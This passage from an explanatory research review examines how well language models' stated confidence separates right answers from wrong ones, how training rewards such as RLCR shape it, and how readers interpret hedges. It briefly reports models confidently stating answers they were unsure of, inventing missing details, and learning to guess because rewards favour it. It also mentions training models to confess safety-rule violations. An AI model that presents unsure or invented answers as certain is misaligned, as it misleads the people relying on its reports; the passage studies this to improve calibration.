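| Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 0.937 | 8 of 99 |
| GPT-5 | Medical | 0.919 | 6 of 108 |
| GPT-5-nano | Medical | 0.644 | 31 of 108 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU, applied subjects | 0.818 | 29 of 250 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU, science | 0.649 | 28 of 250 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU, formal subjects | 0.539 | 41 of 250 |

The top scores are well above the older range, but each is based on fewer than ten errors. If one of DeepSeek's nine errors moved from the bottom of its confidence ranking to the top, its AUROC would fall by about 0.11. The fifth model in the medical test, GPT-5.5, made no errors, so its AUROC is undefined. As models improve, researchers need harder questions to test whether confidence still drops when the answer is wrong.

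GPT-5.4's scores are more troubling for users. Its confidence was a fairly good guide to whether its answers were right in applied subjects, but almost useless in formal ones such as mathematics, where the margin of error for its score (0.45 to 0.63) includes chance level. A person who learned to trust its "90%" on practical questions could be badly misled on a logic problem. A good average score can hide this difference, so the first premise has to hold for the subject the user is asking about.

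Small models tend to do worse, though not always. On the medical questions, GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.873, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.786 despite answering slightly more accurately. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), small Qwen models often had similar confidence in their right and wrong answers until further training separated the two.

Mistakes in the tests themselves can distort all such figures. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their program had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's were in fact right. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while the model had correctly given eight. An error like this in the answer key makes a well-founded 95% look like overconfidence. Correcting the key raised DeepSeek's accuracy from about 86% to 91% and made both models look better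 calibrated. (The researchers did not check answers that the program had marked right, so some undetected errors may remain.)

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and rephrased the request, for example by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% line, so in a system that withheld answers below 80%, the wording would have determined whether those answers were shown.

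Confidence was less informative in longer text. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. The model's average confidence was 92% on the supported claims and 83% on the contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.88, but a reader who saw "83%" beside a false claim would still have had little reason to check it. Five errors are too few for a firm estimate.

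### What imperfect discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to eliminating false answers is models' limited ability to tell them from correct ones. They say models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. A developer who wants a model to make fewer errors without teaching it more facts would therefore have to make it withhold many correct answers too.

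They estimated this cost with a simulation of a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. They drew confidence scores for 25,000 invented answers from two overlapping curves, one for right answers and one for wrong, and adjusted the scores to make them almost perfectly calibrated. The adjustment did not change their order. If the model gives only answers that score above a threshold *t* on the original scale, it keeps these shares:

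- **Right answers kept:** 1 − *t*¹·⁸
- **Wrong answers kept:** (1 − *t*)¹·³

To cut errors from 25 per 100 questions to 5, the model may keep only a fifth of its wrong answers, which puts *t* at about 0.71 (the match with the AUROC is a coincidence). At that threshold the formula gives a loss of about 54% of the right answers, close to the 52% that Yona and colleagues obtained from their random sample. Using their figure, the outcome per 100 questions is:

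| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Errors cut to 5 | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Of the 41 answers that users still receive, 5 (12%) are wrong, so the reduced error rate is less impressive than it looks. For 95% of the delivered answers to be right, the model would need a threshold of about 0.985 and would withhold roughly 97% of its right answers. The 97% figure depends heavily on the shape of the invented curves near the top, but it shows that a strict standard is hard to meet with this much overlap.

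A model loses far fewer right answers as it gets better at telling them from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues estimate the loss at about 28% of right answers with an AUROC of 0.85, and less than 5% at 0.95 or above. They wrote that no reported method came near 0.95 on knowledge-heavy questions. Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash score near that level on trivia, so the gap may be closing for common facts, though nobody has shown this for rare ones.

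GPT-5-mini's behaviour on SimpleQA, described earlier, is a real case to compare with the simulation. If the model's other answers stayed the same when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, its abstentions had removed 73% of its errors but also 27% of its right answers. Treating its choice to answer or abstain as a crude confidence score gives an AUROC of about 0.73, well inside the older range.

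AUROC alone does not determine how many right answers a model loses when it abstains to avoid errors. Model B from the first section has an AUROC of 0.81, and abstaining on its "30%" answers avoids seven-eighths of its errors but loses a quarter of its right answers. Another model with the same AUROC could lose more right answers to avoid the same share of errors. Yona and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole curve of errors against correct answers kept. A method that only makes a model more cautious moves it along its existing curve, while a real improvement keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

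A low AUROC is less damaging if the model hedges its doubtful answers instead of withholding them. In the simulation, the user would still receive the 39 right answers among the 59 low-confidence ones. Checking all 59 would catch 20 of the 25 errors, compared with about 15 from checking 59 answers at random. Catching about five more errors is useful, but it is a modest gain for so much checking.

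### Accuracy against abstention in current models

Yona and colleagues see the same trade-off in results from SimpleQA Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts. They plot each model's accuracy on all questions against its accuracy on the questions it attempted. A model that answers everything has the same value for both, so it falls on the diagonal, and most leading models are close to that line. A few are more reliable when they answer, but they achieve this by declining often, which lowers their overall accuracy. No model scores high on both measures.

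The empty corner is weaker evidence for a discrimination gap than the AUROC values. A model has to answer most questions correctly to reach high overall accuracy, however well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Each model also appears only once, at the level of caution its developer chose. A model near the diagonal may have a good signal of which answers are wrong but not act on it.

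Recent models are still improving more by knowing more than by holding back when they might be wrong. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one. On the public part of the same test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and a 6% higher hallucination rate. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. These models have become more likely to answer, which could happen even if their internal signals were improving.

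Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps models tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Yona and colleagues cite work in which models that reason before answering hallucinated more and were worse at abstaining, perhaps because training rewards them for reaching an answer. Other studies they cite found that reasoning models express their confidence better. Both findings can hold because a model can make more errors and still be better at indicating which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

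### Do models encode more truth than they express?

Some researchers think the discrimination gap comes from the measuring tools. They think training gives models internal representations of what is true, but current probes are too crude to extract them. If so, better probes would raise AUROC without any change to the model.

Yona and colleagues reply that this would require a single representation of truth that covers even the rarest facts, and they doubt that one exists. If a model never learned a scientist's birthday, nothing in its activations could mark the right date. They still think such a representation is worth looking for. They also argue that a model can hedge honestly without one, because it only has to report that its own confidence is 60%, whether or not that figure helps predict if the answer is right. This argument supports faithful uncertainty as a goal, but it doesn't support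 the first premise, which requires confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones.

One piece of evidence against the optimists comes from *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to admit when they had misbehaved. According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but this did not extend to factual errors. They conclude that a model cannot report an error that it does not represent internally.

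That explanation fits firm misconceptions well, because a model that has absorbed a false belief has no uncertainty to report. It fits invented details less well, because a model can show internal signs that it is making something up. When Anthropic tested Opus 5, it used a tool that translates a model's activations into short English descriptions. While the model was inventing facts, some of these descriptions labelled the content as a fabrication. In the same report, Anthropic says it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

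Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. A Claude-based system interpreted the results before people reviewed them. Anthropic doesn't report how often such a readout accompanied an invented fact or how often one accompanied a true statement, so readers can't calculate how well the readouts separate true claims from false ones.

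The most likely explanation is that models make at least two kinds of factual error. Some are guesses that carry some uncertainty, which a probe, a second question or better training might reveal. Others show no more uncertainty than correct answers do, like the trivia errors that Sonnet and DeepSeek repeated every time. Models might be able to warn users about the first kind, but only more knowledge or an outside check will catch the second.

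### Judging whether an idea is new

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Researchers also ask models which ideas are promising or original, and the models' judgments on this appear to be unreliable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which teams used the model for demanding scientific tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details. It overestimated how much novelty minor variations added to existing work, and it cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem.

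"Calibrated" has a looser meaning here than in the trivia tests. The quoted passages include no probabilities to compare with outcomes, and the finding is based on an overall assessment of the teams' work. A proper test would need experts to agree on how original each idea was, perhaps years before it was clear which ideas mattered.

Most participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another). Under such time pressure, few people could search the literature to check whether an idea was new. Asking the model again would not be a reliable substitute, because a model that overrates small variations may overrate them every time.

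## Training models to state the confidence they have

A model's internal signal of confidence is useful to people only if the model expresses it in the text they read. Ordinary training does little to encourage this and can work against it. Several research groups have therefore changed training to reward models for stating their confidence accurately, and their results are the main evidence for the second premise.

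### Why ordinary training hides doubt

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so guessing beats abstaining, as it does on leaderboards. A guess also scores the same whether the model adds "I'm certain" or "this is a guess". This reward changes the model directly, whereas leaderboards influence it only through its developer's choices. In *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, the researcher Mehul Damani explains that a model trained this way "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure".

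Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary assistants their developers had built them from. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the fields they were trained on, when the researchers deleted information needed to solve a problem. The models often invented the missing details. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell.

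Tülu 3 is an open model with a released copy from each stage of training, so its abstention can be compared across stages. Abstention mostly improved while the model was learning to imitate good replies and learning from preferences between replies. It fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

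The reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their working, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but still answer when it is not.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a penalty from the usual reward:

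reward = outcome − (*q* − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. If *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Suppose the model's answer is 60% likely to be right. With a stated confidence of 100%, the reward is 1 or −1, which averages 0.20. With a stated confidence of 60%, it is 0.84 or −0.36, which averages 0.36.

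The general case follows from the algebra in the first section, where the expected Brier penalty came to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) for an answer with probability *p* of being right. Subtracting this from the expected outcome, *p*, gives:

expected reward = *p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the best confidence to state is always the true probability. The model then scores *p*² on average, so it also does better to give the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.36 on average, while one that is 30% likely scores 0.09.

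Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its calibration became perfect and its accuracy fell to zero.

The choice of penalty matters too. A common alternative charges −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. On its own, this logarithmic penalty also favours stating the true probability. Added to the reward for a right answer, it gives an honest model

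*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

For an answer that is 30% likely to be right, this is 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25 = −0.31. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if it is stated at 0% confidence.

| Chance of being right | Usual reward | RLCR, honest confidence | Logarithmic penalty, honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
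| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt earns a higher expected reward than a deliberate error only when the model's chance of being right is above about 65%. Tripling the reward for a right answer would lower that threshold to about 13%, but no finite reward would remove it, because the logarithmic penalty for confident errors has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

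Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer at 0% confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, while with the Brier penalty it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time, with accurate confidence. When they trained on ordinary questions, the model did not learn this strategy even though the logarithmic reward allowed it, and the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than RLCR.

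RLCR trains an unsure model to give its best guess with low confidence rather than abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns an average reward of 0.01, while declining earns at most zero. The user, or software acting for the user, then has to decide what level of confidence is too low.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and two, one or none of them held the facts needed to answer it. The researchers then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In this table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence.

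| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

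The usual reward taught the model to answer HotpotQA questions but left its stated confidence no better than chance at picking out errors. RLCR gave almost the same accuracy with much more reliable confidence estimates. MIT EECS describes a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%, which is consistent with the results on the questions the model trained on. On the unfamiliar sets, the error fell by just over half compared with the usual reward, and the remaining average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large. An AUROC of 0.68 also means that the model's confidence often fails to distinguish errors from right answers, so training it to report its confidence better has not removed the limits of the underlying signal.

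Comparing these methods on a single test set can be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, all the methods reached about 90% accuracy. The model trained with the usual reward gave 85% to 100% confidence for nearly every answer, so it looked well calibrated there by coincidence.

Part of RLCR's gain came from having the model write a short analysis of what might be wrong before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. But changing the reward reduced the error much more than changing the instructions did, since asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis only lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

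RLCR can still leave a model stating only a narrow range of confidence levels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, even before this kind of training, three open models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost always states 95% confidence is rarely rewarded for stating 40%, even when 40% would score higher. After RLCR training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

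To fix this, the researchers first train the model on examples. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that attempt's outcome, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The researchers select equal numbers of examples at each level of confidence so that the model practises the whole range. The model learns only the low confidence from the wrong attempts, not the faulty reasoning.

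With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 14.5 to 8.6 percentage points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general questions. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved less, from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. In Wang and colleagues' averages on mathematics, RLCR alone scored 0.82, against 0.72 for the untrained model. This fits the conclusion that RLCR improves discrimination but leaves room for more, rather than their stronger claim that RLCR alone fails to improve it during training.

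### A small model against the leading ones

The open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues suggest another way to train, which is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question and let the model decide whether to answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the model a random confidence threshold with each problem and set the penalty to match, but it learned to decline at much the same rate whatever the threshold. A possible reason is the effect He and colleagues describe, in which a common training method cancels out the size of a penalty.

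They then had the model state a confidence *q* and calculated what it would have earned across all thresholds *t* from 0 to 1. On their scale, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 2*t* − 1. The program counts the model as answering whenever *t* is at most *q*, and as abstaining otherwise. Abstaining then covers a share 1 − *q* of the thresholds and earns *q* on average, so the totals are:

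- **Right answer:** *q* + *q*(1 − *q*) = 2*q* − *q*² = 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- **Wrong answer:** −*q* + *q*(1 − *q*) = −*q*²

This is exactly the RLCR reward, so scoring a model's stated confidence with the Brier penalty amounts to testing the model at every possible threshold at once.

Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared it with much larger commercial models from 2025, which they simply asked for a confidence figure. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier, tested whether the skill carried over to a different subject. (The calibration error here comes from a smoothed version of the measure.)

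| | BeyondAIME: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Small model after training | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 |

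In mathematics, training made the small model much better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although it solved far fewer problems. Solving a problem and judging whether the answer is right are therefore partly separate skills, and training can improve a model's judgment without making the model larger.

The training partly carried over to factual questions, raising AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 although the model had trained only on mathematics. The small model's calibration error of 0.46 was on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's but clearly higher than Grok 4's 0.31, although the paper's abstract describes it as on par with both. An error of 0.46 is also very large for a model that is right 6% of the time. It must have claimed roughly 50% confidence on average, so a user would do better to assume that every answer was wrong than to rely on its stated confidence.

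Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, though the program could check only the final answer. One version multiplied the steps' confidences to get the overall confidence. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, which may be right for the whole solution even if 80% is far too high for several of the steps. Another version used the lowest confidence of any step, so the model had to single out the weakest one. It was better at identifying faulty steps, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74 for the multiplied version and 0.62 for the untrained model.

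### Flagging doubt before the answer

A confidence figure at the end comes after the model has committed to an answer, and it does not identify which part of the reasoning is weak. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared it with a flag, a set marker that the model writes in the middle of its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact. They used the RLCR reward for the end figure and these points for the flag:

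| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 5 | −2 |
| Flag | 3.5 | 0 |

The order is the same as in OpenAI's ranking of answers, except that it leaves out giving no answer. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, an unflagged answer earns 7*p* − 2 on average and a flagged one earns 3.5*p*, so the model earns more by flagging any answer that is less than about 57% likely to be right.

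Training with the end figure reduced calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors made with a confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

Training with the flag raised the share of wrong answers that came with a flag from 38% to 59%, averaged over six sets of factual questions. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this probably overstates how much the model learned about facts. Before training, the model ended only 59% of its responses with the required answer line, and afterwards almost all of them, so part of the gain may come from following the format. The flags appeared throughout the responses rather than clustering at the end, which leaves time to look something up before the model settles on an answer. But about four in ten wrong answers still carried no flag, so a user could not assume that an unflagged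 answer was correct.

### Matching the hedge to the model's own answers

All these methods need questions with known answers. Faithful uncertainty does not, because it asks only that the wording match the model's internal confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters in this way. For each of 5,654 questions, they:

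1. drew ten answers from the model;
2. measured how often the other answers contradicted each one;
3. converted the result into a phrase, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "very likely" for 80–90%;
4. had another model work the phrase into the answer;
5. trained the original model on the rewritten answers.

They scored faithfulness separately within each band of internal confidence and then averaged the bands. This stops a model from scoring well merely by sounding sure on the many questions where it is sure. A score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence, and 1 is perfect. The untrained models scored 0.52 to 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. After training, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. The 13-billion-parameter model did almost as well on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy fell by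 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

The trained model also produced some odd sentences. When asked who directed "Two of Us", it replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it. This accurately expresses the model's low confidence in its guess, but "I don't know" would be more useful to most people. The model also states its firm misconceptions without hedging, because the training never compares its answers with the facts.

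A developer can also leave the model unchanged and edit its answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and looks up hedging phrases that match the corrected figure. A language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. Across five models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used for the correction. The hedges are no longer the model's own report of its confidence, but that makes no difference to someone deciding whether to check an answer, as long as the correction fits the questions they ask.

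### Examples that go out of date

The simplest way to teach a model to admit ignorance is to train it on examples of questions answered with "I don't know". Models trained on ordinary text need some of these examples because such text rarely contains this kind of doubt. But the right answer depends on what the particular model knows, and what it knows changes. Yona and colleagues call this problem the bootstrapping paradox.

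Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions, finds that it can answer 60, and writes training examples that give "I don't know" as the answer to the other 40. The next version of the model was trained on more text and can answer 20 of those 40, but it can no longer answer five of the original 60. If the developer trains it on the old examples, it learns to say "I don't know" to 20 questions it can answer and to answer confidently on five where it can only guess. The same problem occurs if the developer uses the examples to train a different model.

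*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes several earlier methods that sort questions by whether a model can answer them, then train it to refuse the ones it can't. It notes that this training can make models too cautious or leave them too bold. Eikema and colleagues' hedges have the same weakness, since they record how often one model repeated its answers at one moment, though their method can produce new examples without outside help. Each set takes about 15 hours of computing.

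Reinforcement learning largely avoids the problem because it scores each stated confidence against an answer the model has just given. As the model improves, the confidence level that earns the highest reward also rises. Damani and colleagues suggest that this continual adjustment may be one reason RLCR carried over to unfamiliar questions, though they did not test this explanation separately.

### Reporting a state or copying a style

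Yona and colleagues warn that a model may only learn a rule about when to hedge, and their warning applies to all this training. A rule of hedging on obscure names would work on most questions of the kind the model trained on, but it would fail when the model knew the answer about an obscure name or didn't know the answer about a familiar one.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without that instruction in testing, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had learned to follow the instruction but had not become more candid in general.

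A second test compares different answers to the same question. If confidence depended only on the question, as it would under a rule about obscure names, every answer would get about the same figure. Damani and colleagues drew 16 complete attempts at each question and, separately, 16 confidence reports on a single finished attempt. The figures varied noticeably more across the attempts than across the repeated reports. The trained model was therefore responding to something in the particular solution, though that could still be a surface feature such as a clumsy step.

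A model's stated confidences in competing answers should also add up to no more than 100%. If a model states 70% confidence in 1961 on one attempt and 60% confidence in 1963 on the next, the total is 130%, even though at most one date can be right. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar questions they exceeded 100%, but by much less than the totals of the model trained with the usual reward.

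The model's internals provide some further support. Guo and colleagues found that the untrained model favoured high figures for both right and wrong answers. Training with the end figure shifted wrong answers towards lower figures but left most of the model's internal representations unchanged, which suggests that the model learned to use an existing signal better. Training with the flag changed the later layers much more. A probe of the activations around the first flag could still predict whether the final answer would be wrong, so the flag was related to errors. But it could have reflected how familiar the subject was, which is also stored in the activations.

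As a stricter test, researchers could teach a model one new fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, and change nothing else. A model that reports its own state should then stop hedging about the birthday but still hedge about the person's birthplace, whereas a model that simply hedges about obscure people would hedge about both.

Arguing with a model also tests whether its stated confidence depends on evidence. Suppose a model says with 80% confidence that someone was born in 1961, and the user objects that it was 1963. If the user provides a scanned birth certificate showing 1963, the model has good reason to lower its confidence. If the model lowers its confidence when the user only repeats the objection, it is responding to the user's displeasure. Its confidence also shouldn't change when the user rewords the question without changing its meaning.

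Damani and colleagues checked stability by repeating the same question, without rewording it or arguing with the model. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence shifts with the wording of the request. Success with single, undisputed questions therefore does not establish that a model's confidence would hold steady through a conversation.

### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

Most of the successful training used numerical confidence, but people usually see confidence expressed in words. A model might use "likely" differently from its readers and still be informative if it used the word consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They asked each model to hedge when unsure, measured its internal confidence in every sentence by repeated sampling,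 and averaged the results for each phrase. If sentences with "I think" had an average internal confidence of 0.7, they took 0.7 as the phrase's meaning for that model on that set.

The meanings of the phrases were fairly stable within one kind of task. They predicted the model's internal confidence with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set. For GPT-5, the error more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. For most models, the same phrase also corresponded to higher internal confidence on sets where the model was more accurate. Someone who had learned what a model's "likely" meant on easy questions would therefore trust it too much on hard ones.

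Different phrases also had similar meanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest errors across tasks, 0.12, but its phrases barely differed in the confidence they reflected, which left little room for error. It is stable in the same way as Model A, which outputs "60%" every time.

Most models ranked their phrases in much the same order from one task to another, in large part because the researchers counted sentences without any hedge as a phrase. When they left these sentences out, the rank correlation between tasks, where 1 means an identical order, fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for every model. A reader could generally learn more from whether these models hedged at all than from which hedge they chose.

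These models had not been specifically trained to use hedges. Eikema and colleagues' results show that training can tie phrases to levels of internal confidence and that the link can hold on a different set of questions. Some information is still lost when a model has only a few words to choose from. Wang and colleagues trained the same model to rate its answers "low", "medium" or "high", or to give a percentage. With their preparatory training, the AUROC on mathematics was 0.80 for the three words and 0.86 for the percentages. OpenAI's preference for ordinary phrases over numbers may therefore give users less information, though they lose more when a model's phrases are not tied to its confidence.

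## How people read stated uncertainty, and what it does to trust and decisions

Even a well-placed hedge lets people control what they accept only if they understand it and respond sensibly. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient, "I'm not sure, but these two drugs seem safe to take together." The patient may like the chatbot less, trust it less or disagree with the answer, but could still make the wrong decision about the drugs.

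Liking, trust, agreement and correct decisions can therefore change independently. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice, and cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their decisions. The third premise requires appropriate reliance, which means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones. If a hedge makes people doubt right and wrong answers equally, it lowers their trust without helping them tell the two apart.

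### What readers take "likely" to mean

People attach different probabilities to the same expression of uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues review research showing that the probability depends on the context, the subject and the reader's expertise, although averages across large groups are fairly consistent.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the average probabilities people assign to 115 phrases from studies in psychology, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. "Impossible" averaged 0, "toss-up" 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. They then had language models answer questions with such phrases, which they converted into numbers using the human averages.

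The resulting numbers predicted the models' errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's phrases predicted errors better than semantic entropy, the measure based on repeated answers. On school mathematics problems, its phrases did worse than chance, so a reader would have done better to choose which answers to trust at random than to trust the ones that sounded surer.

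Duan and colleagues attribute the mixed results to models and people using the same words differently. Models often attach much less uncertainty to words such as "possible" than people do, so a reader may doubt an answer that is fairly likely to be right. The researchers wrote a program that gives each phrase the value that best fits a particular model's record. Software can use these corrected values, but a person will still read "possible" in its human sense. The person can't easily learn the model's meaning either, because it can change from one kind of question to another, as the previous section described.

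Readers notice how sure a text sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues asked people to rate the assertiveness of a model's explanations about political claims. The ratings agreed closely with an automatic measure of assertive language but only weakly with the model's internal certainty, so these readers judged the tone accurately but could learn little from it about how certain the model was.

### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence

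Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's internal confidence gets through to readers. Their 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They could not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from its word probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of each, for participants who saw the model's ordinary explanations:

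| | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had a signal that distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones moderately well, but their readers could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the answers were right.

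In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants gave their lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure", so they understood the phrases. But they also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. The extra text did not help readers pick out errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

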